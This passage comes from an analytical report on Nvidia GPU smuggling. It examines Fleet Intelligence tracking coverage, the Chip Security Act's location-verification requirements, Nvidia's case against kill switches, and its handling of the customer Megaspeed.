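Nvidia calls the data "customer managed", but it is on Nvidia's computers. The company could therefore notice if 80 enrolled servers in Malaysia stopped sending data on the same night. That does not mean anyone at Nvidia watches for this. Voltgrid News points out that the November announcement does not say whether BIS will receive the data outside audits.

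### How many chips it covers

Nvidia said in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It gave no total for comparison, but dividing its compute revenue by a plausible average price per chip gives a rough estimate of the number sold. According to its annual filings and the fiscal 2026 figure given earlier, that revenue was about $39 billion in fiscal 2024, $102 billion in fiscal 2025 and $160 billion in fiscal 2026, or some $300 billion in all.

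| Basis of the estimate | Chips sold | Share that 100,000 represents |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 only, at $30,000 a chip | 5.3 million | 1.9% |
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026, at $40,000 a chip | 7.5 million | 1.3% |
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026, at $30,000 a chip | 10 million | 1.0% |

These figures are crude. Compute revenue includes some things other than GPUs, which makes the estimates too high, and a few of the chips will have failed or gone out of use. But the table leaves out everything Nvidia sold between late January and November 2026, which must be millions more chips, so the true share is probably below 1 per cent.

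Fleet Intelligence covered 100,000 chips among customers, while Nvidia wrote in May that it ran hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of smuggling in 2024 alone was also higher, at 140,000 chips.

Which chips are enrolled matters more than how few there are. While the software was voluntary, a company that intended to move its servers to China had good reason not to install it. The enrolled chips were therefore the least likely to be diverted, and 100,000 clean reports would be poor evidence about the rest. Nvidia has started to address this by making the software a condition of doing business for some customers, including neoclouds outside the United States. Some will accept the requirement readily. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that a sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners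 said his company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

### Could not, or did not

Foster said in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips, ThePrint reported. In November 2026 he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Eight months earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

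Foster's account warrants some caution because he sponsors the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the conversation. The bill would also accept inspections or a company's own attestations in place of signals from the chip. Those are plainly feasible, and Nvidia's "this" may have meant any of the three methods.

The rest of the evidence mostly supports him. Timing a message to estimate distance is an old technique, and the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, could already prove its identity to a remote server. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reported that the location option would use security functions present since the Hopper generation, and by December 2025 Nvidia had a version it could demonstrate. According to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of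 AI chip exports*, Google was already using similar systems for its own chips. But Google kept nearly all of those chips in its own data centres, so it didn't have to persuade customers to accept tracking.

In 2025 Nvidia had technical means of checking on Hopper and Blackwell chips after a sale. In May it had the parts of a product but, as far as anyone outside knows, had not finished one, and by December it had a product that it had not yet released. The fairest description of that year, at least for signals from the chip, is that Nvidia had means it did not use. It did check in other ways, since it was visiting some customers and had reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to audit others in 2024. For A100s and older chips, a visit was probably the only reliable method, and it still is.

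Since May 2026, Nvidia has been able to check on a chip if the customer agrees. Nvidia has a lot of influence over whether customers agree, because it sells hardware that every neocloud wants, but it used very little of that influence until the autumn of 2026.

None of this helps with chips that have already been diverted. Whoever runs a smuggled server in Shanghai will not install the agent, and Nvidia has no other way to find the machine remotely. What Nvidia said about second-hand Jetsons in 2024 is still true of those chips.

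## Whether chip tracking should be compulsory

Smugglers will not opt in to tracking, and since May 2025 members of Congress have been trying to make some form of it compulsory. Nvidia has argued that controls built into chips would be dangerous and drive buyers away. But most of its argument is about switching chips off remotely, which the main bill does not require.

### Tracking, kill switches and backdoors

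Location verification checks a chip's position occasionally, whereas continuous tracking would follow it all the time. People often confuse both with kill switches and backdoors.

A chip can have tracking, a kill switch or a backdoor without having the others. A daily location check gives nobody the power to turn a chip off. A chip that worked fully only while its owner kept renewing a licence would have a kill switch, but it would not have a backdoor if every buyer knew about the arrangement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed such licences and argued that they required neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. Continuous tracking does not require any feature in the chip itself. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers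 that they thought were likely to be diverted.

| Proposal | Location verification | Continuous tracking | Kill switch | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's outline, May 2025 | Yes | No | In effect, yes | No |
| Chip Security Act as introduced, May 2025 | Yes | No | No, but it orders a study of related methods | No |
| Chip Security Act, committee text, March 2026 | One of several permitted methods | No | No | No |
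| Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, November 2026 | Yes | Partly, since the software reports regularly | No | No |

Foster's outline came closest to what Nvidia feared. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes it as combining location verification with "boot restrictions", which would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up. Such restrictions amount to a kill switch, because they disable the chip under a rule its owner cannot change. The Chip Security Act, which Foster later co-sponsored, left out the boot restrictions.

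### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main tracking bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers chips by export-control category, regardless of who makes them. As introduced, it applied to the categories for advanced chips and computers that contain them. Those categories include Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips, AMD's equivalents, and Nvidia's fastest gaming cards. They probably do not include the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay just below the limits.

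Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have had to require location verification for every covered chip before it was exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The technique had to be "feasible and appropriate" at enactment, so Commerce could not have demanded a method not yet developed.

The bill would also have required anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export covered chips to tell BIS promptly on getting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had reached the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it. This duty had a large gap, because most sales to South East Asia needed no licence until November 2026. A seller who learned that a Malaysian customer had shipped servers to Shanghai might not have had to report it under this clause.

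The bill would also have let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. Updating that record daily would have come close to continuous tracking, but the bill did not require daily updates.

Nvidia had most reason to worry about the bill's requirement that Commerce and the Defense Department assess, within a year, whether chips needed more than location verification. The departments had to examine ways to prevent tampering, check what a chip is computing, and "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which might make them run slowly or not at all. If the departments identified suitable mechanisms, Commerce was to require them within two years. The bill could therefore have led to a kill switch without another vote in Congress, though it did not mandate one. The departments also had to consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities,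 which is Nvidia's main objection.

### From May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in May 2025. The House version followed on 15 May with four sponsors from each party, led by the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, according to the U.S. Congress record.

The House text soon became more flexible. A redraft of 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted location checks through a trusted server, periodic audits at the customer's site, or certificates from American-headquartered companies that kept continuous control of their chips. An American cloud company could therefore have certified its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian neocloud would have needed an audit or a location check.

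In late August Huizenga tried to attach a version to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His amendment doubled the deadline to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The act that became law that December contained no tracking requirement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement is a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This is less demanding than verifying the chip's location, and a timed reply can often meet it.

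| Version | Commerce's deadline after enactment | What would satisfy the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate bills, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification |
| Proposed defence amendment, August 2025 | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee text, March 2026 | 1 year | Audits, location checks or other methods, as Commerce decides |
| Defence package, December 2026 | Final text not yet released | Location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to press reports |

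Huizenga tried again to amend the defence bill in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a section that began with an assessment of possible mechanisms, in consultation with the public and three other departments. In July lawmakers moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the defence bill, and Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

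The reports about Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, added to support for the bills. Beijing denies that she is a spy. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

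On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senator Scott gave the last approval that the sponsors needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that the Chip Security Act, as it then stood, would instruct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but as of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text.

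#### How much the later versions give up

Warren, who supports the bill, summed it up as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". That describes the 2025 text better than the later ones, which would let Commerce choose inventory monitoring instead. A chip could then leave the country with no way to report its location.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the committee text calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't mean random or unannounced. A customer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. This is a realistic concern, because prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the participants deceived the company's own compliance staff. A signed reply from a chip is harder to fake than a rack of dummy servers.

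Still, there are good reasons to allow audits, since they work for older chips and for data centres with no outside connection. Perhaps the best rule would combine location checks for newer chips with surprise audits for the rest. The committee text would let Commerce write such a rule.

It would also let Commerce write a much weaker one. Reuters reported that a growing number of lawmakers doubt whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick is overseeing Nvidia's exports properly, and they may not want to leave the choice to his department. Commerce could also delay, since a law passed in December 2026 with a one-year deadline would not require it to act until December 2027. At its fiscal 2026 rate, Nvidia would sell more than five million chips in that year, though many would stay in the United States.

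### Nvidia's argument against built-in controls

Nvidia made its fullest public case in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025), objected to hardware that could disable a GPU without its owner's knowledge and consent.

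Reber's argument is roughly that any control built into a chip is a weakness attackers can use, and that hidden controls also destroy buyers' trust. He only implies that buyers who do not trust American chips will go elsewhere and the United States will lose its market, when he warns of irreparable harm to American economic and security interests.

#### Whether a built-in control is a weakness

Reber's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It encrypted phone calls while letting the government recover the keys. Reber correctly writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in it, but the best-known flaw does not quite support the argument. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could make the chip encrypt their calls without giving the government usable access, but this did not give criminals a way to listen in.

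A more recent case would have supported Reber's argument better. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The companies had kept that information for the US government to use.

The premise is strong for kill switches. Someone who stole the means of sending the shutdown command could stop thousands of machines at once, and the rightful operator could do the same by mistake. No plausible rule about who may send the command removes that risk.

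The security objection is much weaker for location verification. An attacker who defeated the check could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, which would undermine the control but not harm an honest owner. Newer chips already hold the secret key that the check needs, so it adds little to the hardware. It does need software on the server and an outside connection, and any added software can have faults. A central record of chip locations would also be useful to someone planning sabotage, and that risk grows with the number of chips listed.

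These drawbacks are real, but Nvidia evidently finds them acceptable, since it now wants neoclouds to run a program that reports to Nvidia's servers. The bill's sponsors can also point out that the bill has never required new hardware, and that software, firmware or physical security could satisfy it.

#### Whether controls destroy trust

Few security researchers would dispute Reber's claim that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but a location check that Congress has debated for a year and a half is not secret. Buyers would know that their chips had it, and if Nvidia published the code, as it has for the Fleet Intelligence agent, they could examine part of how it worked.

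The remaining objection is about consent. Reber rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and the "find my phone" feature because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on. A compulsory location check would be publicly known, but buyers could not opt out of it. A foreign buyer might also reasonably fear that Washington would demand more later. The 2025 bill's clause about modifying chips' functionality gave that fear some basis. A final text that ruled out remote disabling would address it better than any assurance from the sponsors.

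Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Location verification would be closer to a lender requiring a tracker in the car until the borrower has paid for it. Many customers would dislike the tracker, but most would still accept it to get the car.

#### Whether the United States would lose its market

Nvidia had recent evidence for this part of its case. On 31 July 2025, days before Reber's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had one.

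The summons supports Nvidia's commercial argument because the Chip Security Act gave a foreign regulator a reason to question an American product while it was still only a proposal. The act probably would not have covered the H20 even if it had passed.

It was still unclear whether the H20 contained a backdoor. The regulator published no evidence of one. Nvidia was able to build a location check, but that does not show it had hidden one in a product. Reber's denial did not prove the chip had no backdoor, because outsiders cannot examine everything inside it.

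The summons has limits even as commercial evidence. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and in 2026 it also held back large-scale imports of the H200, so it might have found another reason to discourage the H20. Chinese companies seem to have been less worried than Beijing. In the summer of the summons, some were paying a premium for smuggled B200s, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought Washington could switch the chips off.

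A tracking law would matter most to buyers in other countries, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, and China's reaction is poor evidence of how those buyers would react. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted. Buyers could not avoid tracking under the Chip Security Act by switching to AMD, because the law would cover AMD's chips too. Their main alternative would be Chinese chips, which are slower and in short supply. I therefore expect that American companies would lose few sales to a location requirement in the next few years, though they could lose more as Chinese chips improve.

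### Nvidia's lobbying

There is little public evidence that Nvidia lobbied specifically against tracking. Faisal reports that at the December hearing Senator Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat "my bill". Huang did not recall the comment Banks was asking about. The bill Nvidia had fought in 2025 was the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, and had nothing to do with tracking.

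Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (September 2026) that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill. Mills named the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was a candidate for the same package, so the companies may have wanted it left out too, but this is a guess.

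Federal disclosure forms would not resolve this, because they show a company's total lobbying spending for the quarter and the bills it discussed, but not how much it spent on each bill or which side it took.

The clearest opposition to tracking came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents many companies besides Nvidia. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Foster's account of what Nvidia told him privately went further than anything the company had said publicly. If his account is right, Nvidia let its trade association question whether tracking was feasible even though its own staff did not doubt that it was.

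### Whether Nvidia has changed its position

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds in the week that Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Mollman reported that Huang told the Senate hearing Nvidia had developed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The company had not mentioned this purpose a year earlier.

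Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, so the company has not contradicted what it said about kill switches. In his post, Reber did not mention the Chip Security Act or reject location checks as such.

The change gives some customers less choice. Reber defended software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent", but a neocloud that would lose its supply of chips if it didn't install the agent has little freedom to withhold consent. Nvidia now accepts that some customers should have to report on their chips. The remaining dispute is about who should impose that requirement, and the answer affects which chips are checked.

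Nvidia's requirement covers only one kind of customer, which leaves out resellers, ordinary companies with their own servers, and neoclouds in the United States. It would not have applied to Hao Global, the American company in the Texas smuggling case. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act might have worked better there, because manufacturers would probably have built the check into every covered chip, including those that a smuggler bought in Texas. Later versions provide for audits at the "approved destination", which a smuggled chip doesn't have.

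Under its own requirement, Nvidia decides what counts as a suspicious report and whether to act on it, and it loses revenue if it cuts off a customer. The Act would instead have Commerce set the standard and would require licensed exporters to report credible signs of diversion, even when that hurt their sales.

A neocloud that ignores Nvidia risks losing its supply of chips, while a company that wilfully breaks export-control rules risks fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years for the people responsible. Losing that supply may well deter an established neocloud more than a fine would, though not a front company.

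A law could benefit Nvidia commercially. At present a neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can buy from AMD, but the Act would put both companies under the same rules. A law would also be harder to abandon than Nvidia's own requirement, which the company can narrow or drop whenever it likes. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not given a date for that requirement to begin.

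## How Nvidia vets customers, and the case of Megaspeed

Before the autumn of 2026, Fleet Intelligence was voluntary and Nvidia could visit a site only after delivery, so its main protection against diversion was its choice of customers. Most of what outsiders know about that choice comes from three sessions in Congress in the first week of December 2026.

On 1 December the chairmen and senior Democrats of two House committees questioned Huang under oath, in private, for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman and Feldman. The next day the same four questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, for about nine hours. On 3 December Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee for roughly three hours. The House committees' Republican leaders have published a transcript of Huang's interview but so far only a summary of Teter's, so the public knows only the answers from Teter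 that politicians chose to repeat.

### Who ran the checks

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang told the House that Teter was responsible for export compliance, dealings with government agencies and due diligence on customers (the checks a seller makes on a buyer). *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a different account from Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. Meeks said Teter had denied being in charge and had described a group of about 52 people, without making clear who reported to him. He concluded that "there was no one really in charge".

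The two accounts may conflict less than they seem. In many companies the chief lawyer has formal authority over compliance while people in several departments do the work. Teter could stop a sale, since he testified that he had ordered a block on Megaspeed. Nvidia's statement after his interview did not address the discrepancy.

If Meeks's number is right, Nvidia had one compliance employee for every $3 billion of compute revenue in fiscal 2026. That is a small staff for the job, though most of the revenue came from a few very large companies that need little checking.

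### What Nvidia checked, and how far it could reach

Nvidia has not published its vetting procedure. A careful exporter checks a buyer's name against the Entity List, finds out who owns the buyer, and looks for red flags, which are signs that an export may be headed for a forbidden user, use or destination. Nvidia kept its own "no-sell" list, to which it could add companies that the government had not listed. It visited some sites after delivery and had reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers.

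Huang told the House that these procedures were "strong", but he did not know or could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed. The head of a company of Nvidia's size need not know how every customer was vetted, but Megaspeed was one of its largest customers in the region.

Nvidia usually had no contract with companies like Megaspeed, which bought finished machines from server makers (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). The server maker had the customer's order and paperwork. Nvidia could refuse to allocate chips for a named project, but a server maker with chips in stock could still fill an order from a company on Nvidia's no-sell list if nobody had told it that the company was listed.

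### Megaspeed's origin and purchases

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore, with affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, in 2023. BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

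A company of Chinese origin need not have Chinese owners, and Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Ownership was probably the most important thing for Nvidia to get right. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, every controlled server it bought after November 2023 needed a licence. Even servers that never left Malaysia had then been diverted, which Nvidia could not have discovered by counting them.

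Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records cited by Culper Research | $4.6 billion | Imports by one Malaysian subsidiary, December 2024 to January 2026 |
| EconoTimes | $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion | Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs |
| Records seen by Reuters, according to Pritchard | $13.3 billion | "Nvidia deals" |

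The middle estimate, from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), is at least internally consistent, because it works out to about $35,000 per GPU, a normal price for a chip inside a finished server.

*Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the largest figure. At the same price, $13.3 billion would buy about 380,000 GPUs. But the total might include cancelled orders that were never delivered, or count the same server twice if one Megaspeed company bought it and sold it to another. If the figure represents separate deliveries, a perfect count of 136,000 GPUs would have covered only about a third of what Megaspeed bought. Huang could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much it had earned from them.

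### The investigation and the unopened boxes

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published a joint statement on the case on 16 November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up "suspicious activity". Forlini says the investigation began in May of that year. Huang told the Senate that he learned of it in 2024.

Nvidia had some reason not to cut Megaspeed off immediately, since an investigation does not prove guilt and a sudden refusal to sell might have warned Megaspeed that the authorities were watching. But Nvidia could have held back new orders while it checked who owned the company and where its machines were. According to the trade records Culper cites, the Malaysian subsidiary's $4.6 billion of imports began in December 2024, so all or nearly all of that hardware arrived after Huang knew of the investigation.

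In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Huang first publicly denied diversion on 17 May, but the departments did not give the day of the request, so it is not clear which came first.

In June BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, an official inspection to verify that goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. They also interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments have not said what the agents found.

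Huang told the Senate that on one visit Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's staff inspect certain boxes, and that "we got the impression they did not want us to look". Forlini suggests the boxes may have held complete servers. A cloud company can have good reasons to keep servers boxed, such as a new data centre not having power yet, but it has less reason to stop a supplier from looking, particularly as manufacturers usually print a serial number on the outside of the crate.

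Huang said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list because of this refusal, and that he had learned the reason only that week. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, pointed out that Huang had been unable to give the House that reason two days earlier.

### The chief executive's conflict of interest

Huang told the Senate that he had a sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026. US officials suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, and Huang says he does not believe it.

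The relationship was a conflict of interest whether or not the suspicion is right. It began after Commerce opened its investigation, and it continued through the records request, the end-use check, the no-sell decision and both of Huang's public denials of diversion. A chief executive in that position would normally tell the board and leave decisions about the customer to others. Huang says his lawyers advised him not to tell the federal government, but he did not say whether the lawyers worked for Nvidia. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he believed Teter had not known.

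Huang testified that he learned of the no-sell listing only afterwards. If that is right, he stayed out of the most important decision, and the relationship did not stop Nvidia's staff from acting against Megaspeed. It could still have made them scrutinise the company less closely before then, because people are usually reluctant to challenge a customer who plainly has the chief executive's attention. There is no public evidence that this happened.

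Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after the press reported the relationship. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed*.

#### What Nvidia asked BIS

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority summarised Teter's account of his contacts with the investigators in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). In 2025 he learned by email of a meeting about a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang. Both Huangs had attended, with two senior Nvidia executives and a lawyer for Megaspeed. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

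Teter spoke to the Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, probably within days. Shortly afterwards he spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. Teter asked them about the investigation, and they reportedly answered that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual".

A supplier can legitimately ask such a question, because it needs to know whether to keep selling. But Teter had just been talking to the head of the company under investigation, so anything he learned might reach her. If Mast is right, Teter also did not know that his chief executive was in a relationship with her. When the committee asked Teter whether Jensen Huang might have wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". His answer shows that he had doubts about Jensen Huang's motives,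 but it is not evidence of what they were.

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter approached the investigators in August 2025. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the newspaper's account in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. There is little evidence that Teter caused the halt, as the headline suggests. According to the two departments' joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead after the June check, and agencies often hand a case to prosecutors when they suspect a crime. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

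The timing could still be more than a coincidence. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that Meeks and another House Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Commerce for its communications with Nvidia by 1 December. Those records should show whether the investigators stopped work and, if so, who ordered them to.

### Public assurances in late 2025

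The New York Times reported on 9 October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that US officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia responded that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. In December, Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of hardware.

Between those two reports, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. Nvidia later said that by then it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed because of the boxes. Both statements could be true, because Nvidia's staff could have found nothing wrong with the machines they were allowed to see. But people who heard only about the inspections would have thought better of Megaspeed than Nvidia did.

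Huang has also said that Nvidia counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Warren attacked this claim at the December hearing, replying "unless he counted with his eyes closed", according to Decoding Fox News's transcript. She said that chips from Megaspeed were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. Warren was relying on press reports, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even without those reports, Huang's claim is hard to accept, because Nvidia could not have counted chips at affiliates it had not heard of, or chips in boxes it was not allowed to inspect, unless Megaspeed opened those boxes on another visit.

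### When the sales stopped

Nvidia, its chief executive and its general counsel have given three different dates for the block on Megaspeed.

| Who gave the date | Date of the block |
|---|---|
| Commerce and Justice Departments, November 2026 | June 2025 |
| Nvidia's spokesperson, November 2026 | June 2025 |
| Huang to the Senate, according to NPR | June 2025 |
| Huang to the Senate, according to Forlini | July 2025 |
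| Teter to the House, according to the majority's summary | October 2025 |

The difference between June and July is probably a mistake by Huang or a reporter, but the gap between June and October matters. If Nvidia stopped in June, it acted within weeks of the government's request for records and months before newspapers covered the case. If it stopped in October, it kept supplying a customer under investigation all summer, until the month the New York Times published its story.

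The date also affects how to interpret Teter's approach to BIS. When he asked about the company in August, Nvidia either had already dropped it or was still supplying it. If Nvidia was still supplying it, he had a better business reason to ask, but that would be worse for Nvidia, because sales would have continued while its lawyer was worried enough to call the head of BIS.

Most accounts give June, but they may all have the same source, because the government could well have taken its date from Nvidia. The October date comes from sworn testimony, but only through a short summary by politicians critical of the company. The minority's published remarks do not mention the date. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia's spokesperson telling the Financial Times that the June block covered "any further sales or shipments".

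#### A possible reconciliation

Both dates could be right if Nvidia acted twice. In June it may have put Megaspeed's name on its own list, which would have stopped Nvidia's sales staff from dealing with the company. In October Teter may have ordered a wider block that also covered subsidiaries. The majority's summary partly supports this, because right after the October date it mentions that Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed company in Malaysia.

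The trade records also fit. The Malaysian subsidiary kept importing goods, mostly from the server maker Aivres, until January 2026. If servers with Nvidia chips were still arriving after June, the first block had not reached everyone selling to Megaspeed. Some of the late deliveries could have been machines that Aivres had built before the block, or goods without Nvidia chips.

The June measure may also have been a temporary hold that Teter made permanent in October, or he may have given the wrong month. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the dated entry in its no-sell list and any notices it sent to server makers. Senator Scott has demanded all of Nvidia's records on Megaspeed and gave the company until 10 December to confirm that it had told staff to gather them. Huang's messages may not help much, because he testified that he routinely deletes them, according to the House Foreign Affairs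 Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

#### What the server makers knew

Teter also testified about a later block, under which Nvidia has refused sales since November (evidently 2026) to companies associated with Alice Huang's network. The majority wrote that, by Teter's account, Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to the server makers that supply customers in South East Asia.

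The summary does not make clear whether Teter meant only the November block or the earlier ones too. Either way, failing to tell the server makers would have largely defeated the purpose, because Nvidia rarely sold to the blocked companies directly. Perhaps Nvidia feared that a supplier would leak the names or that a company on the list would sue, but those are reasons to word a notice carefully and do not explain leaving the server makers uninformed.

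### Fifty missing chips

According to the same summary, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The majority listed this under "questionable compliance standards". The summary does not connect the 50 chips with Megaspeed, and the questioner may have supplied the number.

Fifty chips fill six or seven servers, worth a little over $3 million. For a customer with 136,000 GPUs, that is less than 0.04 per cent of the total, and a clerical error could easily produce a discrepancy of that size. Nvidia would also have been unlikely to notice the loss. If it had checked 60 of the customer's 17,000 servers at random, it would have had about a 2 per cent chance of picking a missing one. Some tolerance for small errors is therefore reasonable.

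A fixed tolerance of 50 chips is still a bad rule. A small neocloud with 200 GPUs could lose a quarter of them without raising suspicion. Losses could also add up across customers. If a hundred companies each lost 50 chips, the total would be 5,000, half of Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

The reason chips are missing matters more than their number. If nobody can find six servers after a move between buildings, it may well be a mistake, but a customer's refusal to open the boxes they are supposed to be in is a red flag. Nvidia seems to have treated Megaspeed's refusal as one.

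By the committee's account, Teter also questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two intermediaries, and the committee had asked about reports that these might be fronts for smuggling. BIS evidently thinks such diversion matters, since its January 2026 rule kept unlicensed transfers inside China under a presumption of denial. If a licensed commercial buyer could pass the chips to a military one, licensing would do little to keep them from the military.

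### The Entity List and the criminal investigation

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, pointed to a possible loophole for weaker chips, presumably because those made abroad may not be subject to the EAR.

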